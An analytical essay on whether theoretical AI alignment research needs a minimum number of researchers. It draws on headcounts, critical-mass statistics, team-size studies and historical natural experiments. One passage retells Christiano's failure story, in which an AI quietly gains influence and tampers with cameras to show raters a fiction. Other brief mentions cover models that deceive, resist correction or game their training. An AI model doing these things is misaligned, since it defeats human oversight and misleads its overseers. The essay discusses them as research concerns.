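# Whether theoretical alignment research has a minimum scale below which it produces little

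## The claim and what a minimum scale would mean

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the goal of AI alignment research as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. It warns that methods that work for today's models may stop working as systems become more capable. Most alignment researchers run experiments on current models. A much smaller number do theoretical alignment research, which relies more on mathematics and conceptual analysis than on experiments.

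Some researchers think theoretical alignment research has a minimum scale, and that a handful of theorists, however able, will produce little until the effort has enough people and money. Others point out that individuals and small groups made foundational advances in mathematics and theoretical physics. A funder might want to spend a few million dollars a year on alignment theory as a hedge in case the favoured approach fails, but that money would buy almost nothing if the minimum is real and high.

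### Theory, experiment and the worst case

Developers usually make a model behave through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they rate highly. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that this works pretty well for current models but argues that it will predictably fail for superhuman ones, because people cannot reliably supervise a system that understands more than they do. Experiments can test this concern only indirectly until such a system exists.

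Theorists look for reasons to trust a method before anyone builds the system. One such reason is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure reaches an acceptably low chance of unsafe behaviour given enough data and training time. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 to pursue theory on a larger scale, notes that such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution's own proofs will rest on assumptions about the training process.

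Worst-case alignment theory has a harder goal, which is to find methods that would work even if a trained model turned out as badly as training allows. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory nonprofit, described his procedure in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes an algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If the story holds up under scrutiny, he rejects the algorithm. If he can't think of a story, he fills in the algorithm's details, which makes failures easier to see. If he still can't find a plausible failure, the algorithm is ready for someone to build and test.

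Christiano describes how an AI could fail if it predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan and picks the plan whose predicted footage people rate best. In his story, the AI's model of the world is better than its raters'. One possible plan is to acquire influence in ways the raters cannot see, then use it to tamper with the cameras so that they show a convincing fiction. The AI chooses this plan because the fiction looks better than any real future. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, but he rejects the algorithm because the failure is plausible.

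This high bar has some advantages. Finding one failure story is often quicker than measuring how an algorithm behaves in practice, and theorists can work with extreme toy cases, since the method has to work in those too. They also don't need to know what future AI will look like. However, ARC acknowledges that the approach may miss strategies that exploit some helpful structure in realistic models. In 2021 Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story.

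Christiano explicitly argues for theoretical alignment research as a backup to mainstream work. *Returning to ARC* (2026) estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The bets behind those methods tend to fail together. For example, if very capable models learn to game their training however developers arrange it, every attempt to adjust the arrangement fails. Christiano still thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with "a bit of effort" for fundamentally new methods. People who believe in a minimum scale doubt that such a small effort can achieve anything.

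### A field without a paradigm

Part of their doubt comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and model problems that lets researchers build on one another's results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn held that adherence to a paradigm drives science in its normal periods, partly by supplying scientists with puzzles to solve. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a paradigm in this sense. A trained reader can tell whether a paper offers a lower bound or a new algorithm, and roughly how it relates to the field's main questions.

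Alignment has nothing comparable, so researchers often call it pre-paradigmatic. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* defines the word as lacking any generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. It adds that researchers do broadly agree on the cluster of problems that need a paradigm. Dovetail itself works on agent foundations, the attempt to define notions such as agency and optimisation mathematically.

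The label can support the claim that there is a minimum scale. If two groups share no concepts, one group's theorem may be useless to the other, and a few people spread over several programmes may never accumulate results. But Kuhn also thought that a paradigm gains its status by solving a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute, and one person can sometimes do that. The number of researchers would then matter mostly afterwards, once there are puzzles to share out. The analogy needs some caution in any case, because Kuhn wrote about sciences that aim at discovery, while alignment researchers ultimately want a working artefact.

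### Strong and weak forms of the claim

Let Q(N) be the amount of research that N people produce in a year. The weak form of the claim is that output per person, Q(N)/N, rises with N. The strong form is that Q(N) stays close to zero until N passes some threshold.

If output is proportional to the number of researchers, N, then 4 researchers produce a tenth as much as 40. If output grows as N^1.5, one version of the weak form, they produce about 3% as much, which is less per researcher but still something, and there is no particular size at which output collapses. If there is a threshold at 20, they produce next to nothing. If returns diminish, with output growing as the square root of N, they produce nearly a third as much. The claim that there is a minimum scale, meaning a size below which output falls far short of its proportional share, goes further than the observation that larger groups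 do better.

People who argue for growth often do not need the extra claim that the field has a minimum scale. Woods and Ace, in an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, want thousands of people to work on the problem because any newcomer might be a year away from the crucial insight. Suppose each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of having that insight. Ten people then have about a 1% chance, and a thousand have about 63%. The first ten add about 1 percentage point, while the last ten add only about 0.4, because by then someone else has probably had the insight already. This is a good argument for a large field, but it does not show that there is a minimum scale.

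The minimum might apply to a single team, if theorists need colleagues nearby who can quickly find holes in their arguments. It might instead apply to the whole field, if they need enough specialists worldwide to referee, correct and extend their work. A lone theorist can belong to a large field, so the success of individuals is weak evidence about how small a field can be. The minimum might also be a budget for compute and engineers. Resolution wants $100–150 million to start, largely to pay for heavy use of AI models and the security that access to the best of them may require. Pen-and-paper theory needs far less. But Christiano expected applied investment to exceed theoretical investment by orders of magnitude even if theorists found a very good algorithm, so a funder could have enough money to find a theory and still have far too little to use it.

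A requirement for 20 people working at once differs from a requirement for 100 person-years in total, which four people could meet in 25 years. Some theoretical work divides easily into separate projects. In one line of research, ARC is looking for algorithms that estimate a neural network's average output from its weights more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. An ARC researcher calls the work "extremely parallelizable", since one academic could extend the method to transformers (the networks behind current language models) while another works on Turing machines. More people would finish these projects sooner, but a small group could still do them one after another.

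A deadline turns a requirement for a total amount of work into a requirement for a minimum number of people. If a theory takes W person-years and superhuman AI arrives in T years, the field needs at least W/T people now, whatever the nature of the work. With W at 100 and T at 5, that is 20 people. This calculation assumes that each year's results remain useful to the next year's researchers, which may not hold in a field without a paradigm.

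### How many people work on it

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), the most detailed headcount, estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents and non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, has about 500. The technical figure had grown by about 21% a year; if that continued, it would have passed 700 by autumn 2026. These numbers are rough, because McAleese made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years rise with each revision, and inferred that the current total might be 50–100% too low.

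The groups that McAleese's table labels as theory or agent foundations are tiny. ARC has 4 people, Dovetail 5, CORAL 2 and Orthogonal 1. Together they have 12 people, or 2% of the technical total. The table lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the largest agent foundations group, as having ended such work in 2024.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts by research agenda instead, so it includes theorists who work in universities, in government or independently.

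| Theory agenda | What it seeks | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | AI that keeps its goals when it modifies itself | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | Ways to infer goals whatever hardware an AI runs on | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety process works given enough resources | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predictions of a network's behaviour from its mechanism | 1–10 |
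| Behaviour alignment theory | Theorems about what powerful agents will tend to do | 1–10 |
| Other work on corrigibility | AI that accepts correction | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | A theory of how minds come to share concepts | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |

The estimates sum to between 14 and 73 people, excluding general agent foundations, which has no figure. Some names appear under more than one agenda, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the upper end is less reliable than the lower. Arb Research puts the staff who adjust current models' behaviour at over 500 "in some sense". It classes tiling agents, heuristic explanations and behaviour alignment theory as aimed at the worst case, and these agendas have an estimated 3 to 30 people. It also puts AI control, the design of safeguards against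 models that may be trying to subvert them, in this class, but much of that work is engineering, so worst-case aims and theoretical methods only partly overlap.

Both counts predate the growth of 2026. Resolution alone hopes to have 40–80 staff within two years. UK AISI has awarded 60 grants through its £27 million Alignment Project. A count by organisation easily misses academics who take up alignment on a grant.

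The size of the field became the subject of open argument on 12 June 2026, when Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett published *PSA*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. They claimed that almost nobody was working on alignment, by which they meant the alignment of superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than people. They listed only ARC, probably Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people in universities or working independently. They wrote that most of the AI safety community does indirect work, such as evaluating capabilities, assessing risks and shaping policy. They later softened the title, calling the original unnecessarily provocative, but kept the list while admitting that they had no firm view on where to draw the line.

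One commenter replied that "probably a few hundred" people were doing "direct alignment work", counting those who study how models generalise, look inside them for the causes of their behaviour, or develop ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. The commenter included this research because its lessons would probably carry over to stronger AI. The disagreement was hardly about whether theory deserves support, since the same commenter thought that ARC was doing some of the most promising work on the conceptual difficulties and that machine learning researchers and policymakers underrate foundational research.

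Another commenter thought "alignment" in the post could mean either techniques that stay reliable at any level of capability or techniques good enough for the first superintelligent systems, which might then help to align their successors. The second is a much easier target, and far more current work plausibly contributes to it. The list fits neither meaning well. It includes DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide. A commenter objected that debate does not scale indefinitely and that other work on current models belongs on the list just as much.

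The number of researchers who count toward the minimum depends on whose results a theorist can use. If experiments on current models inform theory, the relevant field has hundreds of researchers and may already be past any plausible minimum. If they don't, it has dozens at most, split among agendas that often share little vocabulary.

### What would count as evidence

One small group that produced a foundational theory without a large field around it would refute the strong form as a universal rule. Such cases cannot show how often small groups succeed, because successful groups are better documented than failed ones. Evidence for the strong form would be able groups that produced almost nothing for years while below a certain size, then began producing results once they passed it. A small group that succeeded after twenty years of work would be evidence against a minimum number of people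 working at once, but would be compatible with a minimum total amount of work.

The weak form of the claim is that output per researcher rises with scale. Higher output per head in larger groups would fit it, but good groups also attract people and money, so size may be a consequence of quality. Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes some researchers' circumstances but not others', can help measure the effect of scale itself. If colleagues leave for reasons unrelated to their research and those who stay become less productive, team size probably matters. If those who stay are unaffected, but researchers who lose distant specialists in their own subject become less productive, the field matters more than the team. If there is a minimum budget, groups with enough people would still make little progress until they could pay for compute and engineers.

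A small alignment group's failure would be weak evidence about whether a minimum scale exists. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Suppose that figure is right if there is no minimum scale, and that the chance is zero if there is one and ARC is below it. ARC would then fail 90% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second, so its failure would raise the odds of such a minimum by a factor of only 1.1. Partial results are more informative, since a group below the minimum should produce few of them too.

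## Statistical studies of group size and research quality

*The extensive nature of group quality* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) sets out to measure a critical mass for research groups. It combines a simple model from statistical physics with the grades British universities received in a 2008 national assessment. The critical masses it reports for mathematics and theoretical physics are small, and they are not thresholds below which research fails.

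### Kenna and Berche's model

Suppose a group has N members, who each contribute an average strength a. This strength reflects ability, teaching load, collaborators elsewhere and everything else except collaboration within the group. If collaboration within the group had no effect, the group's total strength S would be aN, and its quality per head, S/N, would be the same at every size.

Kenna and Berche add an average contribution b for each pair of members who exchange ideas. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so

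S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2.

Dividing by N gives the quality per head, s:

s = (a − b/2) + (b/2)N.

Quality per head therefore rises in a straight line as the group grows. Five people form 10 pairs, or 2 per person, while ten people form 45 pairs, or 4.5 per person.

But people can only exchange ideas properly with so many colleagues. Past some size, which Kenna and Berche call N_c, the model assumes that a group splits into subgroups. A new member then adds links within one subgroup, plus weaker links between subgroups, so quality per head rises slowly or not at all. This size is the upper critical mass. The model now has two straight lines, s = a₁ + b₁N below N_c and s = a₂ + b₂N above it, with b₂ smaller than b₁. Since the lines meet at N_c,

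N_c = (a₂ − a₁)/(b₁ − b₂).

Kenna and Berche derive the lower critical mass by asking whether a discipline that can afford one more researcher should add them to a small group or a large one. A small group's total strength is sN, or a₁N + b₁N², so one more member adds about a₁ + 2b₁N. In a large group the same person adds about a₂ + 2b₂N. Setting these equal and solving for N gives a lower critical mass of (a₂ − a₁)/[2(b₁ − b₂)], which is half of N_c.

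The half is easiest to derive if quality stops rising beyond N_c, so that b₂ is zero. One more person adds a₂ to the total quality of any large group, and a₂ equals a₁ + b₁N_c because the lines meet at N_c. In a small group, the newcomer adds a₁ + 2b₁N. The 2 appears because new links raise the colleagues' quality as well as the newcomer's. The two amounts are equal when N = N_c/2. Below that size, the discipline gains more if the newcomer joins a large group.

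The rule is only approximate when b₂ is above zero, because Kenna and Berche use the same N in both expressions although the large group has more members. In applied mathematics, the fitted lines are roughly s = 5 + 2.5N and s = 31.7 + 0.31N. One more person in a group of 30 raises the group's total, sN, by about 50. A smaller group gains that much only once it has about 9 members, rather than the 6 that the rule gives.

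### What the British grades show

In the 2008 assessment, expert panels sorted each group's submitted research into five grades. Kenna and Berche turned the grades into a score out of 100 using the weights in England's funding formula. The score is the percentage of work in the top grade, plus three sevenths of the percentage in the second and one seventh of the percentage in the third. They plotted the scores against group size and fitted the two lines. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) gives results for most disciplines, and *Statistics of statisticians* (Kenna and Berche, 2011) adds results for the discipline of statistics.

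| Discipline | Groups | Lower critical mass | Variation in scores that the fit explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | at most 2 | 29% |
| Applied mathematics, including some theoretical physics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 74% |
| Statistics and operational research | 30 | 9 ± 3 | 60% |
| Philosophy and theology | 80 | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 50% |
| Physics, mostly experimental | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 53% |
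| Computer science | 81 | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 | 41–45% |

Theorists seem to need fewer colleagues than experimenters do. For computer science, three candidate breakpoints in the relationship between group size and research quality fitted the data about equally well, which Kenna and Berche attribute to sub-disciplines with different ways of working. Alignment theory draws on mathematics, theoretical computer science and philosophy, so it is unclear which discipline it would resemble.

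In pure mathematics, Kenna and Berche found no breakpoint. A single line, s = 28.1 + 0.5N, fits the data best, where s is quality per head and N is group size. A group of 4 would score 30.1 and a group of 30 would score 43.1, so the small group has 70% of the large one's quality per head. Varying the slope by its error of ± 0.2 puts that figure anywhere from 63% to 79%. Multiplying quality per head by group size gives total strengths of about 120 and 1,293, so the large group has 10.7 times the strength with 7.5 times as many people. Larger groups therefore have a real advantage, but a group of four pure mathematicians can still do useful work.

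The gap is much wider in applied mathematics. The fitted lines give a group of 4 a score of 15 and a group of 30 a score of 41, so each member of the small group counts for little more than a third as much as a member of the large one. That is well short of a proportional share, which gives some support to the idea of a minimum scale. But the expected score rises in a straight line through the lower critical mass, from 17.5 for a group of 5 to 20 for a group of 6 and 22.5 for a group of 7. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) state explicitly in *Academic research groups* that the critical mass is not a threshold between poor and good research.

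The individual scores in *Statistics of statisticians* also do not collapse for the smallest groups. Greenwich entered 2 people and scored 22.9. London Metropolitan and Plymouth entered 4 each and both scored 19.3, and Liverpool entered 5 and scored 22.1. These were among the lowest scores, but still more than half the average of 36.5. St Andrews matched the average with 7 people, and Nottingham scored 45.7 with 9, higher than Southampton, which entered almost 29.

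Kenna and Berche have sometimes described the critical mass as something more like a minimum. Their 2010 papers describe groups below it as vulnerable to extinction, and Kenna's *Two cultures* (2020) still calls it the smallest size at which a group is viable in the long term. But the grades come from a single assessment, so they don't show which groups later closed, and the model yields only a rule for allocating staff.

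Under that rule, if quality stops rising beyond the upper critical mass, moving three people from a large applied mathematics group to a group of 4 lowers the discipline's total strength, while moving six raises it. The total is highest when the small group has 12 or 13 members. A funder choosing between the two groups should therefore expand the small one in a single large step or not at all. But this reasoning assumes that a large group could use the money instead, and the theory groups in McAleese's 2025 headcount had at most 5 people.

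### Whether size causes the quality

Larger groups might score better because good groups attract money and recruits. Kenna and Berche reply that this process would make quality climb steadily with size until scores neared their maximum, but the curve in the data bends well before that. They accept that success feeds growth, but only as a secondary effect. Their reply doesn't settle the matter, because a successful department may stop growing when its university has no more posts, and that could also bend the curve. Natural experiments, such as the dismissals and migrations studied by Waldinger and by Borjas and Doran, are better suited to testing whether size improves quality or quality increases size.

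Assessors might also favour big departments. Kenna and Berche again answer that such a bias should make scores rise steadily with size. They add that breakpoints appear in archaeology, European languages, and philosophy and theology, whose assessors are unlikely to share the habits of those in the natural sciences, which makes a bias peculiar to one discipline less likely. The effect of a general bias towards familiar departments could still level off once a department is large enough for every assessor to know it.

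Both replies depend on the bend in the data, which is not secure enough to support them. In *Statistics of statisticians*, Kenna and Berche also tried smooth curves with no breakpoint. For applied mathematics, the two-line model explains 74.2% of the variation and a logarithmic curve explains 72.8%. For statistics, a cubic curve does slightly better than the two lines, at 61.1% against 60.3%. A test also could not rule out that the slope is the same on both sides of the breakpoint. Even this fit required them to drop the largest entry, a joint submission from two universities. They prefer the two lines because these follow from a mechanism and because they know of no way to extract a critical mass from a smooth curve. These reasons explain their choice of model, but they also give grounds to doubt that any particular size is special.

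The data include few very small groups. The smallest pure mathematics group had 4 members, so the figure of at most 2 is an inference. Kenna and Berche noticed that the pure mathematics line resembles the one for large groups in applied mathematics, and concluded that every pure mathematics group was already past its breakpoint. The breakpoint would then be at most 4, and halving it gives the figure of at most 2. In chemistry the smallest group had 10 members, which they take as a sign that smaller ones had already disappeared. If weak small groups have also disappeared in other disciplines, the remaining ones make small groups look better than they are.

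The headcounts are also unreliable because universities choose which researchers to submit for assessment. Kenna recalls that Coventry once submitted 9 mathematical scientists, although more than 15 had contributed to the research.

The score averages the grades of a group's work, and the top grade covers everything from very good papers to revolutionary ones. A theorem that founds a new field therefore counts for no more than any other world-leading result. This limitation matters more to someone who funds alignment theory as a hedge, hoping for a rare breakthrough, because the score doesn't distinguish breakthroughs from other top-graded work. Kenna and Berche's model also describes averages, and Berche and colleagues acknowledge that brilliant lone researchers still exist, especially in pure mathematics.

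Every group in the data belonged to an established discipline. The applied mathematics groups alone, all in one country, had about 850 members. The low figure for pure mathematics therefore suggests that a theorist needs few colleagues in the same department, not that a whole field can be that small.

The assessors also broadly agreed on what good work looked like, whereas alignment researchers often do not. In the model, b might be close to zero for two alignment theorists who share no concepts, or unusually high if they arrive at shared concepts through conversation, and the British grades cannot be used to determine which.

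### Small teams and disruptive papers

A field without a paradigm needs new ideas more than refinements of old ones, so the kind of work small teams produce matters. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, *Nature*, 2019) covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. A team here means the people who sign one paper, who may work in a department of any size.

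They used a disruption index, which looks at whether later papers cite a paper instead of the work it built on or together with it. Let n_F be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_B the number that cite both, and n_R the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (n_F − n_B)/(n_F + n_B + n_R).

With counts of 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4, which suggests that the paper partly displaced its predecessors. If the first two counts are swapped, D is −0.4, which suggests that the paper mostly developed existing work.

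*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a 2017 preprint by Wu, Wang and Evans, reports that the disruption of papers falls by 70% as teams grow from 1 to 50 authors. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, and 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Teams of ten were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but rarely wrote a highly disruptive one. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and waited longer for recognition.

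Some of this reflects the kind of research that small teams do, since work such as running a particle accelerator needs many people. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, taking the subject into account, nearly two thirds of the effect remained. According to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans recommends that funders support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts" and expect most of them to fail. In the preprint, however, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers that acknowledged money from several major government agencies. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers, or the need to stick to a funded proposal, might explain this.

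In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) dispute the main finding, arguing that it comes largely from the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more references. When a paper has a longer list, later papers that cite it are more likely to also cite something on the list, which moves them from n_F to n_B. A longer list also increases n_R, which pulls D towards zero. The same pattern appears in randomised citation networks, where there is no real disruption.

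To test this, Huang and Xie deleted references at random from papers by larger teams until their lists were about as long as solo authors' lists. Disruption then rose with team size. They also built a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. They checked both indices against six collections of acclaimed papers, including Nobel Prize-winning work. Depending on the collection, the new index ranks an acclaimed paper above an ordinary one 94–98% of the time, while the original index does so 26–79% of the time.

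Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, defend the original finding, which Wu co-authored. One of their examples is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an ultracold state of matter, made from sodium atoms months after another team had made one from rubidium. The original index gives the paper −0.55, as one would expect for work that extended a recent discovery, while the new index gives it +0.61. They attribute the difference to obscure references. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can never produce a negative score, so many little-known references push the average up. The new index classes 106 of 107 Nobel-winning papers as disruptive, though the original index classes all 107 as developing earlier work.

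This criticism of the new index seems right. A heavily cited paper scores well against any obscure reference, so the index partly measures a paper's influence, and larger teams tend to write more highly cited papers. The index's success at identifying prizewinners gives it little support, since prizes go to both disruptive and developmental work. But the defence of the original finding is incomplete. Lin and colleagues show that larger teams are more likely than solo authors to produce strongly developmental papers, even when their reference lists are equally long, but this does not establish that small teams are more likely to produce highly disruptive ones. The two sides also disagree about whether the original index depends on the length of the reference list.

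Neither ranking is a sound basis for a funding decision. The finding about highly cited papers uses only citation counts, so this dispute does not affect it, and it is evidence that important papers do not generally need a team of five. But those solo authors wrote for large fields. The index also depends on a large field, because a paper can only displace literature that others would otherwise have cited, and alignment theory has little of it.

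### Fields that grow like epidemics

Another line of research looks at whole fields instead of teams. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, in *The power of a good idea*, borrowed equations from epidemiology to describe how Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations about particles, spread after 1949. In the simplest version, people who could take up the idea (S) do so through contact with those who already use it (I), in a population of N. The number of users changes at the rate

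dI/dt = βSI/N − (γ + μ)I,

where β is the rate at which contact converts people, and γ and μ are the rates at which users lose interest or leave. At the start almost everyone is a potential convert, so S/N is close to 1 and the idea spreads if β exceeds γ + μ. The ratio β/(γ + μ), written R₀, is the average number of people whom each user converts before stopping. The threshold is therefore R₀ = 1.

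This threshold does not depend on headcount. A field of five or five hundred people grows if each trains more than one successor and shrinks if each trains fewer. The fits to the historical data start with roughly 11 users in the United States, 4 in Japan and 2 in the Soviet Union, and give average R₀ estimates of about 7, 17 and 6, respectively. These estimates are rough (the best fit for Japan gives 50), but all are far above 1. More than 80% of the early users in each country were graduate students or postdocs, so the supply of young researchers probably mattered more than the initial number of experts.

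The equations track averages and leave out bad luck, which matters a lot when numbers are small. If people join and leave at constant rates, an idea with R₀ above 1 still has a (1/R₀)^n chance of dying out, where n is the number of people who start with it. With R₀ at 1.5, that chance is 67% for one person, 20% for four and under 1% for twelve. A small field is therefore fragile, but the risk falls smoothly as it grows.

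*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) fitted a similar model to six fields. It also found that the number of new publications each year grows as the number of new authors raised to some power. An exponent above 1 means publications per new author rise as the field grows, which resembles the weak form of the claim about scale.

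Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, looked for a different kind of threshold. Early in a field's life, researchers work in separate clusters. Later the clusters join, and a chain of co-authors links nearly everyone. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest this happens when researchers come to share questions, concepts and methods, which is close to what alignment researchers mean by acquiring a paradigm.

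| Field | Authors when the clusters joined | R₀ | Publication exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 114 | 64 | 1.28 |
| Cosmic strings | 228 | 2.6 | 1.13 |
| Quantum computing | 171 | 3.2 | 1.00, later 1.37 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 157 | 9.7 | 1.32 |
| Prions and scrapie | 61 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| H5N1 influenza | 18 | 2.4 | 0.87 |

With an exponent of 1.28, ten times as many new authors produce about 19 times as many publications, compared with only 6 times as many for an exponent of 0.78. The two theoretical fields, inflation and cosmic strings, both have exponents above 1, so theory may gain from scale across a whole field even if a theorist needs few colleagues nearby. But the exponents are based on counts of papers, and papers per person can increase as a field grows without any increase in how much each person discovers.

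The first column is only a rough guide to the minimum size of a field, because it counts everyone who had published on the topic by then, including people who had left or wrote a single paper. It is therefore only loosely comparable with the full-time equivalents in Arb Research's review, where the theoretical alignment agendas have at most 73. The estimates are also unstable. *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, an undated version of the study by Bettencourt and Kaiser, puts the figure for string theory at 79, while the 2015 paper puts it at 915. There is stronger evidence that the joining happens than there is for the size at which it happens. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (Citron and Way, 2018) found it in a large number of fields, using more than 189,000 articles.

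Even a precise figure would not show that a field must reach a certain size before it can make progress. Alan Guth proposed cosmological inflation in 1981, when the field hardly existed, and the clusters joined only after others had taken up the idea. Shared concepts may be what allows a field to grow. Every field in the table grew, so the sample cannot show how often small groups worked on an idea for years without attracting anyone else. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), a review of such models, concludes that they are best suited to fields that are already expanding.

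Alignment theory is probably closer to the stage before that, and quantum computing is the best example of it. Quantum computing grew very slowly for more than twenty years, during which Richard Feynman and David Deutsch published some of its theoretical foundations. Until around 1994–1995, publications rose in proportion to new authors, with no sign that a small field was less productive per person. Increasing returns to scale appeared, with the exponent rising to 1.37, only after researchers had found quantum algorithms that outperform classical ones and had begun to demonstrate them in experiments. Bettencourt and colleagues think that funding and media attention may also have contributed.

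## Natural experiments on losing and gaining colleagues

Good researchers tend to gather in the same places, so the higher scores of large departments in Kenna and Berche's data can't show whether colleagues make one another more productive. The economist Fabian Waldinger describes a related problem in a draft of *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009). A new laboratory can raise the output of everyone in a department, and an economist who doesn't know about it may conclude that the colleagues are helping one another.

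A natural experiment avoids both problems if it removes some researchers for reasons unrelated to their colleagues' productivity. Economists can then compare the change in each remaining researcher's output with the change for similar researchers who lost nobody. Measuring change from each person's own earlier record removes lasting differences in talent, and comparing the two groups removes the effects of events that both went through. The Nazi dismissals of 1933 and the emigration of Soviet mathematicians after 1992 allow such comparisons.

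### Professors who lost colleagues in 1933

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that expelled people with at least one Jewish grandparent, and people it considered politically unreliable, from the civil service, which included most professors. In 1933 and 1934 German universities dismissed 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians, among them Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Göttingen's mathematics department lost more than half its staff, while some departments lost nobody. Waldinger thinks scientists were unlikely to have treated most of the dismissed differently before 1933, because many would not have known that a colleague had a Jewish grandparent. Universities could not fill most of the vacancies quickly, and the shortage lasted at least until 1938, when Waldinger's data end.

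*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who stayed showed no measurable drop in productivity when they lost local colleagues, even outstanding ones. The study's 2009 draft also narrowed the comparison to people in the same specialty, such as theoretical physicists who lost the other theoretical physicists in their department, and still found no sign of a drop.

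This result bears on the idea of a minimum scale because mathematics departments were small. The 41 mathematicians dismissed in those two years were 18.3% of the total, so there were about 224 across 33 universities, or about seven each. That is close to the lower critical mass of six that Kenna and Berche later estimated for applied mathematics, so some departments were probably below that size, especially after the dismissals. If mathematicians stop being productive once their department falls below some such number, this should have happened in the depleted departments.

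However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Yuki Onozuka (小野塚, 2012) reproduces the main ones in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese review of the published article. For mathematicians, each additional colleague is associated with 0.032 more papers a year, with a standard error of 0.026, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.08. At the top of that range, losing five colleagues would reduce a mathematician's output by about 0.4 papers a year. The estimates for physics and chemistry are also slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Onozuka adds that the data don't show how much colleagues talked to one another. If professors in the same building rarely discussed their work, losing some of them would do little harm, and the result would not carry over to a small group whose members argue every day.

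The dismissals might also have helped the remaining professors in ways that hid a real loss. Waldinger found that the dismissals were not associated with changes in career incentives or with the number of ardent Nazis in a department, and that changes in research funding were unlikely to explain the result.

### Losing a co-author

Losing a co-author reduced scientists' productivity more than losing a local colleague. The published article concentrates on local colleagues, so the figures for co-authors come from the 2009 draft. Waldinger estimates there that losing a co-author of average quality lowered an average scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The physics figure was 12.5% in an earlier draft, Waldinger (2008), *Peer Effects in Science*. The loss was larger when the co-author was better. Former co-authors who had not written with the dismissed scientist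 in the previous four years did not become less productive.

Part of this fall is almost automatic, because people who can no longer work together stop writing joint papers. The 2008 draft therefore includes a separate count of the papers that scientists wrote without the dismissed co-author. This count also fell when the co-author was very good, which suggests that the remaining scientists had lost ideas or criticism as well as help with the work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, whom Waldinger cites, studied life scientists whose prolific co-authors had died, and found a similar decline of 5–10%.

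Many of the German collaborators worked at different universities and kept in touch by letter, so a theorist might need one or two close collaborators but not a department. Mathematics is the closest of the three subjects to most alignment theory, but mathematicians wrote together so rarely at the time that Waldinger could not estimate the effect for them. The Soviet evidence does cover mathematicians.

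### Students and the long decline of departments

Doctoral students suffered much more than professors did. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied everyone who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He estimated how much their careers depended on the quality of their department's professors, measured by citations to the professors' work. Talented students usually choose good departments, so an ordinary comparison would exaggerate the benefit of good professors. The dismissals abruptly lowered the quality of some departments but not others, which made a fairer comparison possible.

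A one-standard-deviation increase in professor quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and of ever being cited by 16 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11 per former student. Most dismissed professors emigrated immediately and could hardly go on supervising from abroad.

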